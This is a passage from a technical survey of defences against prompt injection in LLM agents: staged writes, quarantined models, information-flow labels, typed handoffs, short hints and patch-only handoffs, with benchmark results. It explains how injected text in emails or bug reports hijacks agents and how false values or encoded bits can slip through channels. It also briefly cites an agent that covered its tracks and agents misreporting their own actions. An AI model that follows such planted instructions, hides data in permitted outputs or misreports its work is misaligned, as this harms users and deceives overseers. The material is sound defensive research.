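Accounts differ on how far the system itself was to blame. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get the agent to bypass. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw. That is plausible for the injection, since no known filter catches every malicious instruction, but too pessimistic about the leak, because ordinary code can stop a run with access to private data from publishing anything, whatever the text looks like.

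On 29 September 2026, GitHub added requirements of this kind to the specification, although the changelog doesn't mention GitLost. By default, the specification now restricts public writes by workflows that can process private data. Maintainers can opt out unless they use a strict setting, which rejects the opt-out before the workflow runs. The restrictions also cover public logs, because error messages can contain private data. A simpler remedy for the date library is to give the agent read access to the public repository and nothing else.

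### The cost of waiting

An agent that only makes requests can't use the results during the same run. When the date library's agent requests a new issue, the issue doesn't exist yet, so it has no number. If the agent proposes a fix, it can't wait for the project's automated tests and then correct whatever fails. A later run has to make those corrections, and it starts without the first agent's working memory unless the maintainers have arranged for notes to carry over.

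GitHub has reduced this drawback in several ways. The agent can make up a placeholder such as `aw_week1` and use it in later requests. The privileged job replaces it with the real issue number once the issue exists. If two requests use the same placeholder for different issues, the job rejects the ambiguous one.

The agent can also make one request depend on another. For example, it might request a separate issue about week numbers and a comment telling the person who reported the crash about that issue. If the comment depends on the issue, it waits until the issue exists and fails if the privileged job fails to create it. But GitHub provides no rollback, so an operation that has already succeeded stays in place when a later one fails.

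The agent may also misreport its own work. In the specification's example, the recording server returns "success" and an identifier as soon as it has written a request to the file, which confirms only that the request was recorded. An agent that takes this to mean the issue exists may report in its final summary that it opened one. Anyone checking what happened should read the privileged job's record instead of the agent's summary.

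When the maintainers can predict a write, a trusted job can make it before the agent starts. GitHub offers this for what it calls steering issues. The job opens an issue for the run, and the agent reads the comments people post there while it works. People can therefore talk to the agent during the run without giving it permission to write, although their comments are another source of text that could influence it.

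Deferring writes until the agent finishes also makes some attacks harder, because a hostile agent can't adjust to people's reactions within the same run. The agent in AISI's incident covered its tracks after a public challenge. Under GitHub's design, its run would have ended before its code appeared, so it could have covered its tracks only in a new run, and only if the workflow's maintainers had allowed it to edit what it had already posted.

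## Carrying untrusted data without letting the privileged model read it

Staged writes limit what an agent can do after it has read something hostile. A designer can also keep hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. The system still has to deliver that text, as when an assistant summarises emails and its summary includes words that strangers influenced. Ordinary code can store the text under a name, give the deciding model only the name, and insert the text at the end. The name is called an opaque reference because the model can pass it on but can't see what it stands for.

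*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this arrangement for personal assistants. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools and no authority to act, because Willison expects it to "go rogue at any moment". The controller, an ordinary program, sits between the two models, runs the tools and stores the results.

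### Summarising three emails

Suppose a user asks the assistant to "summarise my last three emails and send the summary to my manager". The privileged model sees this request but none of the emails, and it responds with three steps:

```
$emails  = read_emails(3)
$summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", $emails)
send_email(to = my_manager, body = $summary)
```

The controller fetches the emails and tells the privileged model only that `$emails` now exists. It then pastes the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$summary`. Finally, it takes the manager's address from the user's own contacts, replaces `$summary` with the stored text and sends the message.

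If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but the only result can be a strange summary. The privileged model, which is able to forward the inbox, never reads the instruction.

The manager still reads the summary, however, and an attacker could make it empty, false or misleading. Willison warns that such text could also persuade a user to paste private data into a hostile website. Developers can also easily break the separation by accident. If they add an error message that quotes an email's subject line, untrusted text reaches the privileged model. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, but he had nothing better at the time.

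### CaMeL and the origin of each argument

In this example, the recipient's address came from a trusted source. But a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address appears only in some meeting notes. The quarantined model then has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address. The privileged model would send the document there without reading the planted text.

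*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this data injection. The attacker supplies false information, and the agent uses it just as the user asked. It can affect the data flow (the values that go into a tool call) or the control flow (which call comes next). Opaque references protect the control flow, but Bob's address is a data flow problem.

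Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this weakness in 2025 and designed a system called CaMeL to address it. CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A special interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

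The interpreter checks these records before each tool call. Bob's address came from the meeting notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the user's policy doesn't already accept that address, the system can ask the user before sending anything. Somebody has to write and maintain those policies, and people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to all of them.

### Labels and policies in FIDES

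Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, attaches a two-part label to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced the data, and is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive value of each part. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

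(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

In FIDES, combining a trusted secret with an untrusted public web page gives data that is both untrusted and secret. FIDES labels a model's answer the same way, with the join of all the labels in the prompt, because it can't determine which parts of the prompt influenced the answer.

"Secret" is too coarse for most offices, so FIDES can replace the second part of the label with the set of people allowed to read the data. Joining two such labels keeps only the people in both sets. Suppose the user, the manager and Ana may read the first email; the user, the manager and Ben may read the second; and only the user and Ana may read the third. Only the user is in all three sets, so the summary gets the label (U, {user}).

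FIDES hides a value behind a name only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner, which is FIDES's privileged model, can still read trusted details such as a timestamp. Before a tool call, FIDES can check two policies:

- **Trusted action:** untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to make the call, or any argument that the policy requires to be trusted.
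- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

The summary passes the first check if the policy allows a message's body to be untrusted, because the user decided to send it and chose the recipient. It fails the second because the manager isn't allowed to read the third email. A later Microsoft paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), requires only one of the two checks to pass for tools that send data, so the summary would be sent. The reasoning is that users may choose to release their own secrets, as long as no attacker influenced that choice.

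But an attacker could have influenced the summary's contents. For example, an instruction in the first email might make the quarantined model copy a password from the third. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a version of this approach for web browsers, uses a stricter rule. If the data being sent contains any untrusted value, the trusted-action check fails, and the data can be sent only if the recipient is an authorised reader or the user approves.

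FIDES can also add a value's type to its label. It orders types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no values, through choices from a fixed list, to free text. A policy might then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not untrusted free text, influence an important action.

This ordering ranks types but doesn't count bits. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a conversation that has taken in ten yes-or-no answers has the same label as one with a single answer, although it may hold ten bits. A designer who wants to limit the total has to count the answers separately.

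### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The attacks assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against an agent that hid untrusted data. Some attacks still succeeded against the second agent because its planner could choose to open a hidden value. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

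The checks therefore provided the security. Hiding the data mostly helped to preserve utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, as these GPT-4o results without attacks show:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

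FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with the same checks and 84% for the unprotected one. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, because o1 was better at working with values hidden from it.

The perfect security score depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Nobody has a list of the attacks a real mailbox will face, and an injection in a field wrongly marked as trusted would reach the planner directly. They also did not count some attacks that AgentDojo had recorded as successful, including ones that changed a text without causing a forbidden action.

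Zverev and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 56 tasks across 28 simulated websites. They let the attacker choose the output of any model that had read untrusted content, a much harsher test than a fixed set of injections. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the legitimate tasks, depending on the model. Each completed task required an average of 1.84 user approvals, and the experiment assumed that the user could always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. SPIDES also requires website operators to label the parts of their pages.

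### When the next step depends on the text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data turns out to be. If D is the set of possible contents of the user's files and mailbox, and S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the contents are d, the condition is

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

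Summarising three emails is data-independent, because the same three calls work for any emails. "Check my last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent, because the sequence should include a calendar call only if one of the emails contains a request. A planner that sees only `$emails` can't know whether to include that call.

In AgentDojo, about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Fixing the date library is data-dependent at almost every step. The file to open depends on the bug report, and the next edit depends on the error message from the last one, so an agent that saw only `$report` and `$error` would have to guess.

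FIDES lets the planner open a hidden value, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted, as under Biba's more lenient rule, and the planner can no longer take important actions. It can, however, wait to open the value until it has done everything that requires trust.

Alternatively, the planner can ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and read only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into another hidden value, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still invent a meeting, but the planner never reads the attacker's words. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES did not use restricted answers like this, so they don't measure how well the method works.

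There is some evidence that restricted answers aren't safe by themselves. Zverev and colleagues tested a rival defence in which the quarantined model could pass numbers and fixed choices to the main model without tracking afterwards. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded by using false data instead of instructions.

A person can also vouch for the text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten without separate approvals, but an attacker who has slipped in an eleventh task needs to fool the user only once. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning, completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help when it ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent that needed approval for every important action completed 24.3%.

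Another option is to let a temporary copy of the agent read the text. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the copy becomes untrusted while the original keeps its rights, and the copy can return its answer through a channel limited to a fixed set of values. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a malicious copy can still choose a permitted value that is false.

*Flowsh* (2026) applies labels to a coding agent's shell commands and files. Safe changes take effect immediately, and changes that break a policy wait for the user's approval. If the date library required trusted code in its main branch, every fix based on the stranger's report would go to a maintainer for approval.

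### Flows that the labels miss

FIDES covers explicit flows, in which a secret, or something computed from it, ends up in the data that a tool call writes. In an implicit flow, an observer learns something from which calls the agent made. Suppose an agent posts "The office is closed on Friday" in a public channel only if a confidential email mentions redundancies. The message contains no secret, but anyone who knows the rule learns one bit from whether it appears.

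The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that the sequence of calls the agent actually made would still write exactly the same public data if the secret data, and nothing else, were changed. It does not cover what somebody can infer from the agent's choice of that sequence, or from timing and the size of network packets.

Costa and colleagues deliberately chose not to prevent implicit flows. Preventing them would essentially mean forbidding every call that could change public data after any call that could read a secret, and few assistants would be useful under that rule.

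Implicit flows can also occur when the agent is trying to protect a secret. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to clean up documents that mixed real private records with invented ones. An agent's refusal to delete certain records revealed which ones were real, even though the agent had written nothing confidential.

FIDES also assumes that the model itself is trustworthy. As with Dongol's theorem, a hostile planner could act before it reads anything untrusted, so it could delete files or make payments and still pass the trusted-action check. If the deployer requires only one of the two checks for sending data, the planner could also send secrets to anyone. Requiring both would block explicit leaks to unauthorised readers, but it wouldn't stop the deletions or payments.

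### Type-checking the work of a hostile model

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, drop this assumption. Their system, TACIT, assumes that the cloud-hosted model running the agent may be fully cooperating with an attacker. The agent can act only by submitting Scala programs, which a compiler checks before they run.

The check uses capabilities, which are values that give a program permission to do something, such as write to a certain folder or contact a certain website. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function with none is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't write a file or send a message.

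TACIT wraps secret data in a container that accepts only pure functions. In simplified form:

```
secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
secret.map(text => website.send(text)) // rejected
```

The second line produces a number, which stays inside its own container. The third line needs permission to use the network, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. If the agent prints a container, the user sees the contents on a separate channel and the agent sees only asterisks.

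When a task requires understanding the secret text, the agent can send the container to a second, trusted model that runs locally. The reply comes back in another container. TACIT does this to protect the text from an untrusted planner. Willison's pattern reverses the roles, having an untrusted model read the hidden text to protect a trusted planner from it.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using injected instructions and direct requests for secrets from users. With the containers, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. These models were not determined attackers, so the case for TACIT against a hostile model depends mainly on the compiler's rules. Mechanised proofs cover the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues say that the restricted version of Scala they use for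 agents needs a further argument.

Agents did about as well writing checked programs as making ordinary tool calls. Three models did slightly better on customer-service tasks, while MiniMax M2.5's score on software bugs fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, TACIT and CaMeL each had one recorded attack success in 963 trials. TACIT completed fewer of the office tasks (52.9% against CaMeL's 81.4%) and Slack tasks (47.6% against 68.6%), though Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' utility as comparable.

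TACIT doesn't cover timing either. A pure function could run for longer when a secret begins with a certain letter, and the delay could leak one bit to the agent. If the agent is allowed to start other programs, the compiler can't check what those programs do, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

The compiler also doesn't check whether a permitted action is harmful, so under TACIT, as under *Trident*, an agent allowed to edit the date library could add a backdoor to it.

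## Restricting the output to typed values or a few words

An agent fixing the date library needs some details from the bug report, but it may not need the exact words. To start on the leap-day crash, it mainly needs to know which lines of which file to examine, and a quarantined model can supply those as three small numbers. The numbers may be wrong, but they can't contain an instruction to copy the project's credentials.

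The system's designer decides in advance what form the model's output may take, and ordinary code rejects anything else. The form can be strict, such as a number from 0 to 10, or looser, such as a note of at most 100 characters.

### Schemas and constrained decoding

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and value types an output may contain. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a common text format made of named fields. A schema for the stranger's bug report might require four fields, and a valid output would look like this:

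```
{"bug_confirmed": true, "severity": 3, "file_index": 41, "line": 208}
```

A program can check an output against the schema after the model has finished, but constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is still writing. A model writes its output in tokens, pieces of text a few characters long, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the company's software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for valid output. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object but not halfway through a field's name.

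The model can't override this restriction, because the software around it applies the rules. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, which brought it to 93% compliance on the company's test, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%. A hostile model would face the same restriction, but it could still choose freely among the allowed tokens.

Forcing a format can make a model less accurate. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of output formats, the large model Hermes-4-405B was right on its first try 92.5% of the time when it wrote JSON freely and 35.0% under constrained decoding. Some weaker models improved under the same constraint, so a designer has to test the specific model and schema together.

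### Gaps between the schema and the decoder

A decoder may accept a schema without enforcing all of it. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of constrained decoding tools, distinguishes three levels of support. A tool has declared coverage of a schema if it processes the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if all its outputs in a test obeyed the schema. It has true coverage if it permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits. Tests can't establish true coverage because they check only some of the possible outputs, so a hostile model might still produce an invalid output that the tests missed.

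Providers also enforce different parts of a schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numeric ranges, string lengths and maximum array lengths as unsupported, so a designer can't use a range to keep a severity score between 1 and 5, but can list the numbers 1 to 5 as the only permitted values. According to Google's *Structured outputs*, Gemini supports ranges and maximum array lengths. But Google Cloud's *Structured output* states that Google's cloud platform ignores unsupported schema fields, and string length isn't on its list of supported fields. A 100-character limit set there may therefore be ignored without an error message.

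Output can violate even a fully supported schema in a few cases. If a Claude model refuses a request, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, and an output that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of a field. The decoder also doesn't guarantee that values from a fixed list will match the schema's capitalisation.

A program on the trusted side should check every handoff again, including the ranges and lengths, and pass on the parsed value instead of the model's original text. For a choice from a fixed list, the program can ignore capitalisation when it looks up the value, then send its own copy. If the check fails, the program should send a fixed error code, because an error message that quoted the failed output would let free text through.

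### Free text inside valid JSON

A schema can require a field to contain text without limiting what the text says. In an example from Google, a model classifies spam by choosing a type from a fixed list, but it also writes free text in a `reason` field. OpenAI suggests adding a separate field for the model's reasoning because it can improve the answer.

Free-text fields such as `reason` are useful when a person reads them, but they can carry a prompt injection to a privileged model that reads them. An injection in the bug report can make the quarantined model write a second injection in `reason`. The result is still valid JSON because the grammar doesn't restrict what the text between the quotation marks means.

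The simplest remedy is to leave such fields out of the handoff. If a maintainer wants to see the explanation, the controller can store it under an opaque reference. The quarantined model can still reason before it answers, because Anthropic applies the grammar only to the model's final output, not its thinking. The controller must discard the thinking, since no schema restricts it.

Free text can also enter in less obvious ways. If a schema lets the model add its own fields, their names can contain instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this by requiring schemas to forbid extra fields. A web address has a recognised format, but its path can spell out a sentence. A fixed list is safe only if the designer wrote or vetted its entries. For example, a list built automatically from the titles of open bug reports would contain whatever strangers had typed.

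### Type-directed privilege separation

The FIDES tests didn't cover restricted answers. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025, revised May 2026), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built and tested three agents around the idea. In these agents, the quarantined model can send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a vetted list, and can combine these into objects and short arrays. It can also set opaque references, but it can't send free text.

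The shopping agent searches an online shop for a product that matches the user's request. Customer reviews help it judge quality, but anyone can write one. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. It also reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description. The design therefore treats the seller's text as trusted, which would be risky in a marketplace where anyone can sell.

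The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed set and puts the description of the meeting in an opaque reference. The privileged model compares the slots with the user's calendar. If none suits, it picks new times, and a separate model that has not seen the other person's emails writes the reply.

The bug-fixing agent needs a more elaborate handoff. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three fix sizes and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as code that probably contains the bug or a test that covers it. The agent sends file numbers because file names would be text. Trusted code looks up each file's name in a list it made before the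 run.

A planner that has seen only this handoff writes three plans for the fix. A quarantined judge, which has seen the bug report, compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. A privileged agent then writes the patch on a clean copy of the code, using the handoff and the chosen plan.

Jacob and colleagues compared each agent with an undefended version:

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
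|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The defence didn't reduce the performance of the shopping and calendar agents, because a few numbers or time slots hold almost everything those tasks need from the untrusted text. The bug-fixing agent solved about 81 of 180 real bugs, a third fewer than the undefended agent, which solved about 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in bug reports. For example, a stranger might explain that 29 February 2023 should produce a clear error because that date doesn't exist. The typed handoff can include the right line numbers and the label "boundary-related issue", but not a description of what the library should do instead.

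The attacks in these tests were fixed texts containing instructions unrelated to the task. An attack on the bug-fixing agent counted as successful if the patch included an extra file specified in the injected text. The zero success rates are still convincing for this kind of attack because they follow from the design. A field that holds only a line number can't contain a sentence, however the bug report is worded.

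Jacob and colleagues' method guarantees only that the agent writing the patch has read none of the attacker's text, although they call the resulting patch "guaranteed to be safe". The agent could still write a harmful patch if the handoff misled it or if the agent itself is hostile. If the same hostile model fills every role, restricting the quarantined copy makes little difference, because the privileged copy can add a backdoor without receiving any message from it.

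### How much a typed handoff can carry

A typed handoff with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, as *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves for the output of a program. The average can be much lower than this maximum. An example program in *NIFuzz* (2025) reveals about 0.0013 bits on average, but 2 bits when someone chooses the most revealing public input.

Each shopping review has 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs of scores, so it can carry about 6.9 bits. For a code region in a project with 1,024 files of up to 1,024 lines each, the sum is

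log₂ 1,024 + log₂ 1,024 + log₂ 1,024 + log₂ 8 = 10 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 33 bits.

These four terms are for the file, first line, last line and role. If the trusted program also rejects any region whose last line comes before its first, the capacity falls to about 32 bits.

| Handoff | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
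| Bug category and size of fix | 52 × 3 = 156 | 7.3 bits |
| One code region | 2³³ | 33 bits |
| Up to five code regions | About 2¹⁶⁵ | 165 bits |
| 100 characters from an alphabet of 95 | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
| A whole number without a range | No limit | No limit |
| A list of yes-or-no answers without a maximum length | No limit | No limit |

The last two rows show why a safe-looking type isn't enough. Computers store text as numbers, so any message can be written as a whole number. A 1,200-bit message, which is 200 characters in an alphabet of 64, fits into a number of about 362 digits. A list of 1,200 yes-or-no answers can carry the same message, one bit per answer. The provider's limit on output length would eventually stop the model, but usually only after thousands of tokens.

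The privileged model would still have to decode such a message and act on it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays to prevent this kind of attack, but their general list of permitted types sets no range for integers. Restricting an integer to the range from a to b reduces its capacity to log₂(b − a + 1) bits. A program that stores the value as a 64-bit integer and rejects anything larger allows at most 64 bits.

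Trusted code can reduce the attacker's influence further by combining values. Suppose four honest reviews give a product support scores of 7, 8, 9 and 9, and an attacker adds a fifth. The median is 8 if the attacker's score is 8 or less, and 9 otherwise. The attacker can choose among eleven scores but can produce only two medians, which is one bit instead of about 3.5. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (2025) defines a measure for this:

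control = ln(values the attacker can produce) / ln(values the variable can take).

The result ranges from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control). Here it is ln 2 / ln 11, or about 0.29. But if the attacker can add five fake reviews to the four honest ones, the fakes are a majority and control rises to 1.

### Twin Agent and short hints

Typed handoffs take work to design. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a schema for bug fixing, and the schema still lost a third of the fixes. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows a little free text instead.

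Their system has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't run any commands. The Safe Agent can run commands and edit the code but can't see the report. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters. Both agents then see the result of the Safe Agent's next command.

A hint can be short because it needs to supply only what the Safe Agent is missing at that moment. For the date library, a 74-character hint that conveys what the typed handoff couldn't might read, "29 Feb 2023 should raise a clear error; 29 Feb 2024 should parse normally."

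The hints could also express an instruction, so the types no longer provide a guarantee. Hu and colleagues limit the length of each hint, relying on the observation that successful injections against the strongest models tend to be long. Their software cuts or blocks any hint over the limit, and a language model then checks each hint for signs of injection. They also instruct the Safe Agent, in its prompt, to treat hints as background information.

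Hu and colleagues tested the design on SWE-bench-injected, a set of 232 real bugs with injections added to the reports, and on AgentDojo, where they allowed hints of 200 characters. These are the results against fixed attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Agent | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | No communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
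| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The agent with no communication solved nothing, because it had no information about what was wrong with the code. Twin Agent solved about three more bugs than the undefended agent, which could easily be chance. More importantly, it lost none of the undefended agent's utility, though it cost roughly twice as much per bug. The comparison is a little unfair to CaMeL, because Hu and colleagues cut its permitted retries from ten to three to save computation. They put its original score at about 35%.

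Utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on AgentDojo's Slack tasks but rose in the other three environments. On a third benchmark, which simulates customer-management and finance software, Twin Agent reduced attack success from 10.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

An attacker who knows the design can do better. Hu and colleagues searched automatically for hints that might make the Safe Agent misbehave, and separately tested whether a bug report could make the Explore Agent pass on a chosen hint. The Explore Agent always passed it on, so the only protection comes from the restrictions on the hint and the Safe Agent's own judgement. No attack succeeded when the Safe Agent took only a single step. Over complete runs, malicious hints got past the checker at least once in 57 of 232 cases. The Safe Agent carried out the attacker's goal in 11 of those 57, an attack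 success rate of 4.7% across all 232 cases.

Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 cases five times each, and none of the 55 runs failed. They conclude that the original failures were random, which is plausible, but the repeat runs don't show that the true failure rate is below 4.7%. If every run had a 4.7% chance of failing, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no failures in 55 runs. At that failure rate, an attacker who filed twenty bug reports would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

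The test probably also understates what a capable attacker could do. Hu and colleagues considered attacks that unfold over several hints too expensive to design. The 657-bit limit applies to each hint, so thirty hints could carry nearly 20,000 bits. The limit also assumes an alphabet of 95 characters. If the software accepted any Unicode character, a single 100-character hint could carry about 2,000 bits.

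Limiting the output's length offers less protection if the Safe Agent already shares the Explore Agent's wrong goal. Persuading an honest Safe Agent may take many words, but a Safe Agent that shares the goal needs only a signal to start acting on it.

### A valid value can still be false

Type checks confirm that a value has a permitted form, but an attacker can still supply a false value that passes. An injection in the bug report could make the quarantined model return `bug_confirmed: false` for a real security hole. The output would satisfy the schema and contain no instruction, but a program that closes unconfirmed reports would leave the hole open. A model could also make this error without an attacker. OpenAI warns that the values in a valid output can be wrong, and Google advises developers to check them.

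Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their definition of prompt injection and list it as a limitation of their method, so their zero attack success rates don't measure it. The shopping test comes closest, because it counted an attack as successful if the agent rejected, for whatever reason, a product it would otherwise have bought. One poisoned review never had that effect, but it was written to make the agent leave the page, and a review written to earn a low score might have worked better. Zverev and colleagues' browser experiments found a few successful attacks of this kind.

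Short hints have the same weakness. The attacks on Twin Agent tried to create or delete files unrelated to the bug, which a checker can recognise as suspicious. A false claim about the bug itself, such as that an important safety check is causing the crash, can fit into 100 characters and would look like an ordinary hint. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

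Capacity is a poor guide to this danger. One false bit that approves a release can do more harm than a false 33-bit code region, which might only waste a run. The measure of control in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* has the same limitation, because it treats all values as equally dangerous. In one of that paper's examples, two software flaws let an attacker choose among the same number of sizes for a write to memory, but one flaw is less dangerous because its larger writes only crash the program.

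Designers therefore have to consider what each value can cause. If a false value only adds a label that a maintainer can remove, checking its type and range may be enough. If it could cause the program to approve a release or close a security report, the program also needs evidence that the value is correct. Asking the same model several times may not provide that evidence, because the same injection can corrupt every answer.

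Choosing different fields can make the value easy to check. The quarantined model could return a date that is supposed to crash the library, as a year from 1 to 9999, a month and a day, instead of a yes-or-no answer about whether the bug is real. A trusted program could then run the library on that date in a disposable environment. The date can carry about 22 bits, compared with one for the yes-or-no answer, but the test exposes an invented crash when the library reads the date correctly. The test can't prove that a bug is absent, so if the date doesn't crash the library, the report should stay open for a maintainer.

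## Handing over a patch and nothing else

A typed handoff can give an agent the location of the leap-day bug, but the fix has to reach the project as code. The narrowest practical form for code is a patch, or diff, a text file that lists the lines to remove from and add to a known version of the project. In a diff-only handoff, only the patch leaves the agent's environment.

### From the starting commit to the review

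Git, the version control system that most software projects use, stores each version as a commit and identifies it by a hash. For the date library, the handoff could have eight steps:

1. A trusted program records the hash of the commit that the agent will start from.
2. The program puts a copy of that commit in a disposable environment, where the agent can edit and run whatever it needs.
3. When the agent has finished, an export program writes the differences between the copy and the starting commit to a text patch.
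4. The operator deletes the copy.
5. A separate job, with no credentials, applies the patch to a clean checkout, meaning files fresh from the real repository.
6. The job lists every file that changed and rejects the patch if any change breaks the project's policy.
7. A test job builds and tests the result in another new sandbox.
8. A maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it.

The agent can rewrite the history in its own copy, so the later steps must use the trusted program's record of the hash.

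GitHub Agentic Workflows follows much of this sequence. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system exports everything the agent has committed since the original checkout as a patch. A separate job applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge that branch. If the main code has changed since the checkout, the job first tries to apply the patch to the newest version. If that fails, it applies the patch to the agent's starting commit and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. A patch that fits the newest version produces a combination of code the agent never ran, so the tests have to run after this step.

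One example on the same page gives "bundle" as the default format. A Git bundle is a packed file of commits that people can't read until they unpack it, so a project that wants a text patch instead should select it explicitly.

Accepting the agent's whole working folder would bring in much more than the fix, including compiled files and the Git hooks that caused some of the sandbox escapes. A patch omits these and lets the maintainer read a dozen changed lines instead of comparing two folders.

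A built program is even harder to check. The agent could hand over a correct patch along with a package that contains a backdoor, and reading the patch would not reveal the backdoor. Provenance for the build could help, but the maintainers can avoid the problem by building the release themselves from the code they reviewed.

### Flaws in the tools that apply patches

The job that applies a patch has to parse text that an attacker may have written. GNU patch, a standard Unix tool, accepted patches written as scripts for ed, a text editor that can run shell commands, so a crafted patch could run commands on the machine that applied it. Developers fixed this flaw in 2018 by making ed stop at an invalid line instead of skipping it.

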